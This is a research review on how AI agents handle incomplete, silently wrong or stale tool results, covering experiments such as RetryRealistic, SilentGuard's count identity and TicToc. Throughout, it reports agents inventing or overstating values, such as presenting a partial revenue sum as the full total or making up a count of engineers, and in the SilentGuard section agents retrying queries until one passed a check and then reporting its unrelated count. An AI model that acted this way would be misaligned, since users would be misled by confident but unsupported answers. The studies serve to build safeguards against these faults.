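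These drops are large, but some of the clear wording included instructions as well as facts. One instruction was not to tell the user that a word was absent from the document. Jeffries acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the facts. In one published example, the original wording permitted the agent to tell the user that the word did not appear in the transcript, so part of the comparison is between permission and prohibition. Disclosure alone may account for more of the drop for totals, because "Showing the first 20 of 4772 documents" answers the user's question directly, but nobody has tested that.

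Clearer wording barely helped with identifiers. The user wanted the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number. All but two of the archive's document numbers were also valid scan numbers for unrelated items, so an agent that confused them would get a success status and a scan of the wrong item. Even when the text labelled the number as `doc:1064`, agents usually presented it as a scan number. Only 7 of 120 answers correctly stated that the output contained no scan number. Jeffries concludes that code has to enforce the difference, for instance by making the scan tool reject any number not marked as a scan number.

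The experiment was a stress test on known defects from one system, so its rates don't measure how often agents make such claims in practice. Each agent also had to answer from a single result and couldn't search again.

### What agents do with partial data

Kaynar and colleagues did let agents investigate further. They built RetryRealistic, a test environment with real files and databases, a local web server and a command line, and gave four agents 30 multi-step tasks. In each run, they introduced one of nine faults: a timeout, a network error, a locked database, a missing item, a denied permission, a login requirement, a failed command, garbled output, or partial data returned as a success. Every task had another route to the right answer.

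Of the 2,100 runs with a planned fault, 17.3% ended in an invented answer, where the agent asserted a wrong or unsupported value. Partial data had the highest rate of any fault, at 38.3%. When the agent was refused permission, the rate was 15.3%, and in 78.1% of those runs it gave no result or reported that the data were unavailable.

The figure for partial data probably understates the rate of invented answers. In 84 of the 307 runs where the fault occurred, it changed nothing, for example because the tool had only one row to return. If all the invented answers came from runs that lost data, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

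In one case, an agent had to report total revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows. They added up to $32,000, which the agent reported as the total "across all rows". The true total was $48,750. Doubling the partial sum would also have been wrong, because the missing rows added up to only $16,750. Kaynar and colleagues call the agent's answer fabrication, which seems harsh, since the agent added correctly and could truthfully have said "the rows I received total $32,000".

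A separate count is probably the check most likely to have caught this. If the rows came from a file, the agent could have counted its lines with `wc`, which the test environment allowed. Repeating the call would probably not have helped, because the fault degraded repeated results too. In 91% of the runs where a tool returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

The researchers then tested whether the content of the faulty result was responsible by changing only that content and keeping the tool and the point of failure the same. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with a valid but empty result, and 16.0% with an explicit message that the data were unavailable. They also got more tasks right after the explicit message than after partial data (60.5% against 42.0%), presumably because it prompted them to look for another route. The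 gap was small for the weakest model, Llama-3.1-8B, which invented answers in 33% of runs even after the explicit message. The experiment did not test partial data with a notice of what was missing, which would be the most useful comparison for builders.

An agent can still reach the right answer when its harness cuts a tool result. Sehgal and colleagues put the faulty cut back into a repaired harness while keeping the agent, model and tasks the same. The agent named the right culprit in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. But with the cut, its median number of tool calls rose from 53 to 68, and the number of computations it ran rose from 18 to 32. It could still find the culprit because that process was the busiest in the trace and appeared near the top of other tables.

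An agent might find a less conspicuous culprit harder to recover. On the production trace, where the missing list was the main evidence, the agent was right in 3 of 6 runs with the repaired harness and 0 of 5 with the faulty one. Eleven runs are too few to settle whether the cut caused the difference. The form of the damage may also matter, since broken JSON is visibly broken, whereas partial data in RetryRealistic looked like a normal success. Garbled output in that test led to invented answers in 16.4% of runs, less than half the rate for partial data.

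### Checking the finished answer

A builder can have another program or model check the agent's answer before the user sees it, instead of checking each result. Kaynar and colleagues tried this with a monitor that combined code with a stronger model. After an error appeared, the model reviewed the agent's steps and could suggest corrections. The code then looked for the answer's main values in the tool results and recomputed sums, counts and averages from the rows received. If the answer contained no value to check, the agent had to restate it. Finally, the model checked that the answer addressed the original question.

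Across all nine faults, the monitor reduced invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8% and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. With partial data, invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with 324 runs in each group, that difference could be due to chance. A version without the model's final check had no benefit on partial data, with an invented-answer rate of 40.7%.

The monitor helped so little because partial data produce no error. It never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. Recomputing the answer with code doesn't help either, because the code has the same incomplete set of rows as the agent. For the revenue task, it would add up half the rows and get $32,000, so the wrong answer would pass.

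Telling the agent to be honest has a similar limitation. With an added instruction to report unavailable data and never make up a value, invented answers fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, mostly after explicit errors, but went from 38% to 40% with partial data. An agent that thinks it has all the rows has no reason to report that some are unavailable. Letting agents reason before acting did help, since invented answers on partial data rose from 38% to 52% without that step.

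Jeffries found the same weakness in verifiers, models that judge whether a tool result supports an answer. For each case he wrote a false answer, such as that the archive contained exactly 20 documents from 1920, and gave it to three verifiers with each wording of the result. For search limits, totals and estimates, the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the original wording and rejected it all 90 times with the clear wording. The error about 1920 is understandable, since "Found 20 document(s)" does appear to support the false answer. For identifiers, the clear wording reduced acceptance only from 60% to 47%.

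A follow-up test examined what a verifier needs to catch these errors. It used 46 false answers that agents had written after reading the original wording about search limits or totals. Two verifiers saw each answer with or without the missing facts and judged either whether it was supported or whether it was correct.

| Question to the verifier | False answers accepted, tool result only | False answers accepted, missing facts added |
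|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 96% | 61% |
| Is the answer correct? | 98% | 0% |

Asking about correctness made no difference without the facts, because the verifiers had nothing to contradict the answer. When they had the facts but were asked the narrower question, they still accepted most answers. This may be a reasonable reading of the task, since a tool result can support an answer that is wrong. But every answer in the test was false, so a verifier that rejected everything would also have scored 0%. The test shows that these models can reject such errors when they have both the facts and the right question, but not how many good answers they would reject.

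In practice, the missing facts, such as the true number of matches or the point where the search stopped, have to come from the code or the source. Jeffries therefore wrote a prompt that has a coding agent list every formatter in a program and compare each one's output with what the code did. Two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, ran it on an older copy of the archive system. Both found the two known defects that were still present, and together they reported twelve others, including a search that retrieved five results and passed on only three. The prompt also exposed the faults in Hermes and OpenClaw, and a maintainer of OpenClaw accepted the fix. The results are promising, but Jeffries already knew the archive system's defects when writing the prompt, and nobody has measured how many defects the prompt misses.

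The prompt covers formatters, so cuts made by the harness need a separate test. Joshi recommends running the harness on tools that return nothing, far too much text, or text containing secrets, and then checking the length limit, the saved file and the exact text sent to the model. The test doesn't require a model, so a builder can run it automatically whenever the harness changes.

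## Testing whether the tool answered the request it was sent

A result can be complete and still answer a different request from the one the agent sent. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched a commercial database for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. They tried four versions of the request, and each returned a success status with no error.

| Seniority filter | Company size filter | Results |
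|---|---|---|
| `vp` | `51,200` | 28,417 |
| `vice_president` | `51,200` | 0 |
| `vp` | `51-200` | 160,884 |
| `vp` | none | 160,884 |

The first request used the vendor's own term and format. The vendor doesn't use the term `vice_president`, so the second request matched nobody, and an agent could easily conclude that companies of this size have no vice presidents. The third request had a hyphen where the vendor expects a comma, and the search ignored the size filter. We can tell because leaving the filter out gives the same count.

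An agent that made only the third request and saw only the count couldn't detect the fault. 160,884 is a plausible number, and a correct tool would return the same response to a request for vice presidents at companies of any size. To detect the fault, a program has to check the request against the documentation, check the returned records against the filter, or send more requests and compare the answers.

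### How often APIs ignore part of a request

Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs. Ten ignored at least one misnamed filter and returned the unfiltered count. The chemistry database ChEMBL, for example, reported 2,921,148 matches when the correct number was 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter if its value contained a typo, such as a bad date. The researchers could test page size on 14 of the APIs, and six of those returned shorter pages than requested without an error. Overall, 11 of the 15 failed silently at least once. The researchers chose the mistakes, so the results don't measure how often agents make them.

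Li and colleagues studied what predicts a silent failure. They sent 219 altered requests to 27 vendors through Monid, a service that provides access to many commercial APIs and checks each request against a published schema. Some schemas state a constraint in a form a program can check, such as a list of allowed values. Excluding requests that the server interpreted correctly, all 111 that broke such a constraint produced an error. When only a written description stated the constraint, 44 of 61 failed silently.

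Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached the vendors. The comparison shows what a validator can enforce, but we don't know how the vendors would have handled the rejected requests. The researchers disclose that they are affiliated with the organisation that runs Monid. Their survey of 2,501 public API descriptions doesn't depend on Monid, however. They found that only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any constraint that a program could check, though some of the others, such as free-text search terms, don't need one.

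The same study shows how easily agents run into these gaps. One people-search tool had a department filter whose description gave a single example, "executive". The filter accepted `marketing` and `sales`, but returned nothing for `finance` or `engineering`. Twelve models had to use it for ordinary requests, and in all 88 scored attempts they chose a term the filter didn't accept. When Li and colleagues listed the accepted terms in the schema, the models chose an unaccepted term in 0 of 89 attempts.

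Agents rarely recovered from an empty result. Of the 94 runs that ended with one, agents had tried another term in only 11, and none of these attempts worked. In 41% of the runs, they told the user that no matches existed, and in 12% they made up a figure. One agent answered that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies, a number the tool had not returned.

### Checking the request before it runs

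The easiest test is to compare the request with the API's published parameter list. This takes no extra queries. If the agent sends a filter called `organism` and the list has no such parameter, the harness rejects the request and returns the valid names so the agent can correct its mistake.

Checking parameter names against the tool's schema doesn't catch a wrong value under a valid name, unless the schema also restricts the values. It also misses filters inside a search string. For example, the NCBI gene database expects `human[orgn]` within the search text to limit a search to human genes. The agent can use a parameter list to rule out `organism=human`, but not to find out what to write instead.

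Builders also can't assume that a gateway already does this. When Li and colleagues sent an undeclared parameter to five endpoints through Monid, one rejected it, and the other four ignored it and returned normal results.

### Comparing the tool's answers with one another

A value swap repeats the request with a different value for one filter. If the order tool from the shop example returns 340 orders for one customer number and 340 for another, it is probably ignoring the customer number. In Dip and colleagues' tests of real APIs, this check caught 26 of 28 misnamed filters that the APIs had ignored.

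Two customers may have the same number of orders by coincidence, so a harness should also compare some of the records. Li and colleagues compared the count and the first five rows. Counts in a live database can also change between queries, which can make an ignored filter look as if it had an effect. One of their queries returned 3,216,043 matches and, two calls later, 3,216,042. They therefore sent each basic query twice and allowed for the difference. Even when counts are stable, changing the filter's value shows only that the filter does something, which may not be what the user wanted.

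If the result is a list of records, a program can check that each one matches the request's filter, as well as look for duplicates and missing rows. For example, if the agent requested March orders, a result that includes an April order fails the check. This only works if the records include the field used in the filter.

The count identity works even when the tool returns only a number. Suppose 120 records meet condition A, and 45 of these also meet condition B. The other 75 must meet A but not B. The harness requests all three counts and checks that 45 + 75 = 120. If the tool ignores B, all three queries return 120, and the check fails because 120 + 120 is not 120. The harness does not need the correct count of 45 to detect this fault.

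In general, let F be the full filter, C one of its conditions, and G the filter without C. If N is the number of records that the tool reports, then

N(F) + N(G and not C) = N(G).

Dip and colleagues' system, SilentGuard, tests this for every condition, because testing only the last one can miss a fault. If the catalogue holds 400 records, 160 of which meet B, and the tool ignores A but applies B, then "A and B" returns 160, "A and not B" returns 240, and "A" returns 400. The first two counts add up to the third, so the test passes even though the answer to "A and B" is wrong. Removing and negating A exposes the fault, because "A and B", "B and not A" and "B" all return 160, when the first two should add up to the third.

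The table applies the test for condition B to several other faults.

| What the tool does | A and B | A and not B | A | Does the sum match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 45 | 75 | 120 | Yes |
| Adds 1 to every count | 46 | 76 | 121 | No |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Ignores the word "not" | 45 | 45 | 120 | No, although 45 is right |
| Interprets B too broadly | 60 | 60 | 120 | Yes, although 60 is wrong |

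The last two rows show the test's limits. A tool that can't handle "not" fails even if its original answer was right. A tool that matches `tumor` to anything beginning with those letters passes, because it still divides the 120 records into two groups whose counts add up. The identity tests only whether the tool's answers are consistent with one another, so a tool can pass with wrong answers.

Dip and colleagues trace the idea to metamorphic testing, which Chen, Cheung and Yiu described in 1998. Testers often don't know a program's correct output, but they may know how its outputs for related inputs should compare. Segura and colleagues applied this to web APIs in 2018, using relations they worked out by hand for each API. The count identity is also a simple form of query partitioning, which Rigger and Su used in 2020 to find bugs in database engines. They split a query into parts whose results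 must add up to the result of the whole query. SilentGuard runs this kind of check on each call while the agent is working.

Rigger and Su split queries three ways because a condition on an empty database field may be neither true nor false. If 5 of the 120 records have no value for B, a correct tool may return 45 and 70, which add up to only 115. SilentGuard uses only the two-way test, so it could raise a false alarm here, or when totals are estimated or changing. The identity held on all 25 live queries that Dip and colleagues tried, but that is a small sample.

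Not every operation allows these tests. The researchers read the documentation of 13 public APIs and found that 56 of 84 operations allowed a value swap, 47 allowed a check of each record, and 25 allowed the count identity. All 84 had a published parameter list.

### Rules about what a result should look like

Another approach is to write rules for each tool's results in advance. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives every tool a precondition, which must hold before the call, and a postcondition, which must hold before the agent can add the result to its store of trusted facts. Dip and colleagues describe these postconditions as hand-written. On three types of task from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tool servers, GPT-5.2 succeeded 57.0% of the time with both kinds of condition and 46.2% without the postconditions.

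The postconditions that Liu and colleagues give as examples check only for fields and their types. A video search passes if every entry in the returned list has a title and a link, even if the search ignored the topic. Another postcondition rejects a weather report that gives the temperature and "sunny" but not the humidity, although the user only asked what the weather was like. Postconditions rejected the result in 11.8% of tool calls, and more than half of these rejections were for empty results. Some of those empty results may have been correct, since a search can have no matches.

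A builder could write a stronger postcondition, such as one requiring every returned order to have the requested customer number. This is the same as the record check, but someone has to write it for each tool.

*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a program that learns rules from past good responses. It keeps a rule only if the rule held in every example and there were enough examples. If a price was positive in at least three responses and never zero or negative, the program requires it to be positive in future responses. If the flight number in the response always matched the one in the request, the program requires it to keep matching. Other rules cover missing fields, data types, known categories, the order of dates and linear relations between numbers.

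On difficult workflows from ToolMaze, a benchmark that plants faults in multi-step tasks, the rules flagged 79.6% of the silent faults and 1.39% of the good results. They caught only about 46% of the faults that an author who had not seen the rules based on reports of real incidents. With one of the two models tested, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

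Such rules are poorly suited to detecting ignored filters, because an inflated count is still a positive number in the right field. In Dip and colleagues' tests with wrong counts, learned rules fired in 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of those without one. A rule that the response must repeat part of the request is more promising, but it only helps if the tool includes that part in its response.

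When a rule fails, Outcome Monitors leave the result in place, add a warning and list other tools that could do the step. Across four models, this raised the share of completed ToolMaze workflows from 10.9% to 28.1%. In a later experiment, the harness attached a warning to every result. The warning alone had almost no effect, but adding the list of tools raised completion by 11.4 percentage points, so agents seem to have benefited mainly from learning which other tools they could try.

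### Warning the agent or withholding the value

Dip and colleagues tested what a harness should do when a check fails. They gave agents 36 questions about a catalogue of 400 synthetic records. Each question asked how many records met two or three conditions, and the catalogue returned only a count. The researchers planted six types of fault, such as dropping the last filter, joining conditions with "or" or adding 1 to the count. The fault affected every call, so asking again didn't help. The figures are averages over seven open-weight models.

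| What the harness does when the count identity fails | Wrong answers with a fault | Lowest and highest model | Correct answers with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 32% and 87% | 84.9% |
| Warns the agent | 70.1% | 19% and 87% | 86.3% |
| Warns, and the prompt allows "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0% and 59% | 83.5% |
| Withholds the count | 1.7% | 0% and 4% | 84.9% |

The warning had little effect on the answers, but agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 on runs without a fault to 0.43 after a warning, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The scoring counts any wrong number as a wrong answer, even if the agent says the number failed a check. A user would be better off with that answer than with the same number without that caveat, so the 70.1% somewhat understates the warning's benefit.

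The tasks also told agents to return `count=<n>`, which may have led them to give a number even when they had no reliable one. That would help explain why permission to abstain made such a difference, as the option to write `FAILED` did in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. Permission helped only in combination with a failed check. With a general prompt that warned about unreliable tools and let agents abstain, 73.3% of answers were still wrong.

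Before withholding a count, SilentGuard repeats the failed call once. If the result fails the check again, SilentGuard removes the count and tells the agent not to guess. It then rejects any final answer whose number doesn't come from a query that passed the check, and after two rejections it answers that the count cannot be determined. A wrong number can reach the user only if it passes the check, so the low rate of wrong numbers is partly built into the design. The more informative finding is that withholding did not reduce accuracy when the tool worked.

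One test used a second model as a judge. When the judge saw only the request and the result, about 71% of answers were wrong, whether the harness passed on the judge's verdict as advice or used it to block the result. When the judge also saw the counts from the extra queries, 71.2% of answers were wrong with advice and 6.1% with blocking. Blocking is therefore of little use without evidence of the fault, and most agents don't act on that evidence unless they are forced to.

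Hiding the failed count from the agent also matters. One version of the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed count visible, and 8.8% of answers were wrong. Agents often kept trying other queries until one passed, then reported its count even though that query answered a different question.

Three versions of GPT-5.6 gave similar results.

| Model | No check | Warning | Warning and permission | Count withheld |
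|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.4% | 11.3% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 62.3% | 53.9% | 35.9% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.0% | 63.2% | 45.1% | 1.4% |

Wrong answers on runs with a fault fell from 70.2% to 0.5% on average. A warning was nearly enough for Sol but not for the other two. Warnings also came with a drop in average accuracy on fault-free tasks, from 92.1% to 71.8%. This drop is puzzling because the check raised no false alarms on such tasks when the researchers ran it without a model. Outsiders can't investigate because the researchers ran the tests on an internal platform at Genentech, their employer, and company policy prevents them from releasing the logs.

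Asking the GPT-5.6 models to check the count identity themselves worked badly. They gave few wrong answers (4.5%), but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell to 20.4%, probably because they mostly declined to answer.

### Results on real APIs

Dip and colleagues also gave the seven open models counting tasks on nine real APIs, with one filter name slightly wrong in the documentation. The APIs ignored the wrong name. The percentages leave out a few runs in which the agent never answered.

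| Check | Wrong | Correct | Said it could not determine the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 3.5% | 6.0% |
| Value swap only | 17.8% | 25.7% | 55.2% |
| Parameter list only | 21.0% | 70.8% | 7.0% |
| All of SilentGuard | 21.3% | 69.5% | 7.9% |

For this mistake, the parameter list did as well as the full system. It also led to many more correct answers than the value swap, probably because a rejection that lists the valid names lets the agent fix the request, while a value swap shows only that something is wrong. With the GPT-5.6 models, the full system cut wrong answers from 57.8% to 8.9%.

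Most of the remaining errors came from the four APIs that expect filters inside a search string. With SilentGuard, the open models were wrong 29% to 57% of the time on these APIs and at most 6% of the time on the other five. The researchers later applied the count identity to the final queries behind 60 of the wrong answers, and it would have caught only 8. In 38 cases the counts were consistent because the agent had written a valid query for something else, for example by searching for a plain word when it needed to search a specific field.

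The parameter list does not help when the documentation gives the right parameter name but the wrong format. In another test, the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the date format as DD/MM/YYYY, which the API ignores. With only the parameter list, every answer was wrong. The full system reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, mainly through the value swap, but only 2.9% of answers were correct and the rest gave no count.

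### What withholding costs

SilentGuard avoids wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. On the catalogue tasks with a fault, correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of the lost answers probably came from the fault that breaks "not". This fault usually left the original count intact, so agents without a check were wrong only 6.2% of the time, but the identity still failed. The harness can't identify which of the three counts is wrong, so withholding the answer is defensible even though the user loses a correct one.

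SilentGuard lost more correct answers when the answer was a list of records. On fault types that the researchers wrote after finishing the method, wrong lists fell from 37.8% to 11.5%, but correct lists fell from 56.7% to 7.1%. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses λ points. SilentGuard then scores better than no check only if λ is greater than (56.7 − 7.1) / (37.8 − 11.5), or about 1.9. For the catalogue counts with the original six faults, the threshold is about 0.2. A builder who can estimate λ can use this threshold to decide whether to withhold answers.

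These figures all assume that a fault is present. If a quarter of calls were faulty, SilentGuard would answer 67% of the catalogue tasks and get 3.3% of those answers wrong, while agents without a check would answer 90% and get 24.6% wrong. The check also raised the average time for a run with a fault from 9.2 seconds to 18.9. Testing the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught just as many faults and cut the extra queries per faulty result from 5.2 to 2.3, but a good result still needs every query.

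The harness can also try to repair the count. In one version, which the researchers call auto-repair, it recomputed the count in other ways and released the new count if it passed a check. This worked well on the original six faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and 3.0% wrong. The researchers then wrote six new types of fault and ran 216 tests on the harness without a model.

| Six new fault types | Wrong | Correct | No count given |
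|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 132 | 84 | 0 |
| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Auto-repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%, and all 53 that remained came from faults that the count identity can't detect. Auto-repair gave more correct answers but nearly twice as many wrong ones, and in 49 cases it marked a wrong repair as verified. When part of the database failed to respond, the repair raised wrong answers from 20 to 34 out of 36. The "verified" label would have given users more reason to trust these counts than the original ones.

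For brief faults, sending the call again can work better. On ToolMaze tasks in which only the first call failed, agents completed 60.4% of tasks when the harness sent every call twice and 47.6% with SilentGuard, which could rely only on learned rules there. However, sending every call twice repeated an average of 2.36 bookings, payments or messages per run, so a harness should only do it for calls that don't change anything.

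### Faults that pass every comparison

Some faults leave all of a tool's answers consistent with one another. Dip and colleagues built an extreme case, an API that inflated every filtered count and adjusted its answers to the extra queries so that the sums still matched. The count identity detected 2.8% of the wrong counts, and choosing the conditions at random didn't help. Detecting these faults requires an independent source, such as a second database or a direct count of the files. An ordinary bug can have the same effect, as with the tool that interprets a condition too broadly.

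The agent can also send the wrong request. Li and colleagues asked models to find certified pre-owned cars with a tool that accepted `cpo`, for certified pre-owned, but whose description listed only "used or new". In all 23 attempts, the models searched for used cars and got 21 plausible results. The tool answered that request correctly, so a check would have to compare the request with what the user wanted to catch the error. When the researchers added the accepted values to the schema, the models stopped making such substitutions.

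## Checking that a result is still current

A tool result can be exactly what the agent asked for and still be out of date by the time the agent uses it. Suppose a clerk at the shop counts 12 coffee machines at 18:00 on Sunday and enters the number in the database at 9:00 on Monday. The agent's stock tool reads the database at 11:00, and at 15:00 the agent promises a customer one of the machines.

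The four times that matter are when the fact held (Sunday at 18:00), when the source recorded it (Monday at 9:00), when the tool fetched it (11:00) and when the agent acts on it (15:00). If the result includes only the fetch time, the count looks four hours old at 15:00 but is 21 hours old. If nobody has updated the count, calling the tool again at 14:59 will just return Sunday's number.

Only the shop can shorten the delay between counting and recording. A builder can shorten the delay between recording and fetching, for example by connecting the tool to the live database instead of a nightly copy. The agent and its harness control only the last delay. To judge a result's age, the agent needs the current time and as many of the earlier times as the source can supply.

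### How quickly a result goes out of date

The agent has to compare a result's age with how often that kind of fact changes. A share price can be wrong after a few seconds, while a list of the European Union's member states is usually still right a year later.

The simplest model assumes that changes arrive at random, at a constant average rate r. The chance that a value is unchanged after time t is then exp(−rt). If the agent can tolerate a probability e that the value has changed, it needs exp(−rt) to be at least 1 − e. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the longest time it should wait before refetching:

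t = −ln(1 − e) / r

For a price that changes once every 30 days on average, r is 1/30 per day. If e is 5%, −ln(0.95) is 0.0513, and the agent should refetch after 0.0513 × 30, or about 1.5 days. The interval is much shorter than 30 days because the changes are random, so one is as likely tomorrow as on any later day. The chance that the price has changed reaches 5% only at the end of the 1.5 days. If the agent uses the price at random moments during that time, the price will have changed in about 2.5% of cases.

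A fact's age should be measured from when it was last known to hold until the agent acts. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, use the same model to show that fresh evidence at the time of a decision isn't enough. However recently the agent checked a fact before deciding, the chance that it still holds when the agent acts is at most exp(−r × delay), where the delay is the time between decision and action. For the 30-day price and an order that goes out three days after the decision, that limit is exp(−0.1), or 90.5%.

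The limit is lower for a decision that depends on several facts. If they change independently, their rates add up. With five such prices and a 5% tolerance, the agent should refetch them after only about seven hours.

The model fails when changes follow a schedule. If the shop changes its prices at midnight on the first of each month, a price fetched on the 2nd stays current for weeks, while one fetched at 23:59 on the last day of the month is out of date a minute later. The agent should refetch after each scheduled change instead of using the formula.

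Changes can also come in bursts, as Merimi and colleagues acknowledge. A price that changes ten times during a week of sales and then stays the same for ten months averages about one change per 30 days. An agent using the formula would check far too rarely during the sales and needlessly often afterwards.

How often a source changes is often unknown. Documentation from the C++ Alliance, a software organisation, describes a rule of thumb that treats a web page as fresh for roughly 10% of the time since it was last modified. Under this rule, a page modified a year ago counts as fresh for about five weeks, and one modified yesterday for about two hours.

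If changes arrive at a constant rate and the fetch happens at a random moment, the rule gives a 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%, chance of a change before the limit runs out, whatever the rate. For a 5% risk, the agent should set the limit to about 5.3% of the time since the last change. This requires a trustworthy date for the last change, which many tools don't return.

A tool can also reload a page at intervals set in advance. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that monitor web pages, includes a waiting tool that reloads the page after 180 seconds and doubles the interval after each reload, up to a maximum of 480 seconds. This method doesn't require an estimate of how often the page changes, but it only suits pages where noticing a change up to eight minutes late does no harm.

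### Expiry times and revalidation on the web

Web caches, which store copies of responses to answer later requests faster, have an established way to handle this problem. *HTTP Caching* (RFC 9111), the internet standard by Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, defines a response's freshness lifetime as the time from when the server generated it to when it expires, and its age as the time since the server generated or last confirmed it. A cache can reuse the response without contacting the server as long as its age is less than its freshness lifetime.

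The server usually sets a response's lifetime, for example with `max-age=3600` for one hour. The `Age` header shows how much of that lifetime has already passed, so it doesn't restart when the response passes through several caches. In the C++ Alliance's example, a response with a lifetime of 3,600 seconds has already spent 1,800 seconds in another cache, so the next cache can reuse it for only another 1,800. If the server hasn't set a lifetime, a cache may estimate one, for example with the 10% rule.

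After a response expires, the cache normally revalidates it by checking with the server whether the stored copy is still valid. If it is, the cache can keep using the copy without downloading it again. An agent's harness could do something similar if the order tool offered a quick call that returned only the date of a customer's latest order update. The harness would fetch all 340 orders again only if that date had changed.

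The standard also requires a cache without a clock to revalidate a stored response on every use. Like such a cache, a language model has no clock unless the harness gives it the current time.

Fielding and colleagues use "fresh" to mean that a response hasn't expired, but a fresh response can still be out of date. The expiry time a server sets is an estimate of how long the content will probably stay unchanged, and it may be wrong. Revalidation is stronger evidence, but it only shows that the cache's copy matches the server's. If the order API reads from yesterday's copy of the database, revalidation can succeed even though the result is a day old.

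The Model Context Protocol doesn't require an expiry time on tool results, so a builder may have to set an age limit for each tool. The builder should also check that a repeated call reaches the source. In *ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark that uses mathematical tools, the harness stores each result under the tool's name and arguments. If the agent repeats a call, the harness returns the stored result and reminds the agent not to repeat itself. This makes sense for arithmetic because the answer doesn't change, but with a tool that counts stock, the agent would get the old count again and might treat it as confirmation. A harness that caches results that can change should show when each was originally fetched and let the agent bypass the cache.

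### Whether agents notice that time has passed

A builder could instead let the agent decide when to call a tool again. Agents adopted planted search errors more often on questions whose answers change quickly, so they seem to have some sense of which facts change quickly. But that doesn't show that they can judge when to repeat a call.

Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested this with TicToc, a dataset of 1,864 conversations across 76 scenarios. Each conversation ends with a question that the agent could answer from an earlier tool result. Each also has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The table gives the average gaps.

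| Type of information | Small gap | Medium gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-changing, such as regulations | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Changes from time to time, such as hotel availability | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
| Fast-changing, such as stock markets | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool or answer directly in each of the 5,592 cases. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 cases where people had a clear preference, which was for a tool call in 1,112 and a direct answer in 1,904. They then averaged two rates for each model: how often it called a tool when people preferred a call, and how often it answered directly when people preferred a direct answer. A model scores 50% if it always calls a tool or never calls one.

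None of the 18 models scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Without timestamps, the best score was just above 55%. That lower score is weak evidence about the models' judgment, because the three versions of a conversation look identical without timestamps. Adding timestamps often made models call tools more, whether or not people saw a need for a call.

The models may have scored low because they didn't consider the time. The reasoning of six Qwen3 models contained a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases and any time-related word in at most 16%. Trouble subtracting dates doesn't seem to explain the low scores, because most models did no better when the researchers stated the elapsed time directly, as in "2 minutes passed", and the rest improved by at most 4 points. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, even when the elapsed time was similar, so they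 may use the number of turns as a rough guide to a result's age.

A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped o3 and o4-mini substantially, but not most of the other models. Training worked better. Cheng and colleagues trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios using direct preference optimisation, and all five improved greatly on the other 26.

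The study measures agreement with people, who can be wrong about how quickly something changes, and it leaves out nearly half of the cases because the annotators weren't sure. The models are also old. Still, a harness can compare a result's age with a fixed limit without this judgment, so there is little reason to leave clear cases to the model.

A more recent experiment tested whether labelling a result's age helps. Zhi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, asked GPT-5.5 to check that a file was approved for sharing and then share it. The approval it received came from another task and was for a different file. The agent acted on a very stale approval in all ten trials when the researchers hid the fields describing the result's age, and in six when the fields were visible, so the labels may have prevented four wrong actions.

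This is weak evidence that labels help, since with only ten trials per condition, a difference of four could be due to chance. The visible fields included `result_age=high_stale`, which directly labels the result as stale, so a plain date might help less. The agent also acted on every fresh or moderately old approval, with or without the labels, although it should have rejected them because they were for the wrong file.

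### Decisions overtaken by later news

An agent may also decide long before it acts. Merimi and colleagues describe an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces a substation shutdown at 19:50 that will cut power to the restaurant's district. The choice was right at 13:05 but will be wrong by dinner. Checking the restaurant's own page again might not reveal the problem, because the notice mentions only the substation.

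The proposed ledger records each decision, its deadline for changes, the evidence for it, and background facts such as which substation supplies the district. As news arrives, a program attaches each item to the decisions it seems to affect. The model rereads a decision at its deadline if any news is attached to it, then keeps or changes its choice.

They tested this on 128 invented decisions. Later news made half of them wrong. Sometimes the news mentioned the chosen option or something listed in the evidence for it, and sometimes it mentioned only something in the background facts. The table shows how often the final decision was right.

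| News sent to each decision | Share of decisive news delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3-235B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Items that match the decision and its evidence | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Items that match these or any background fact | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
| Items that match the decision, its evidence or a watch condition | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
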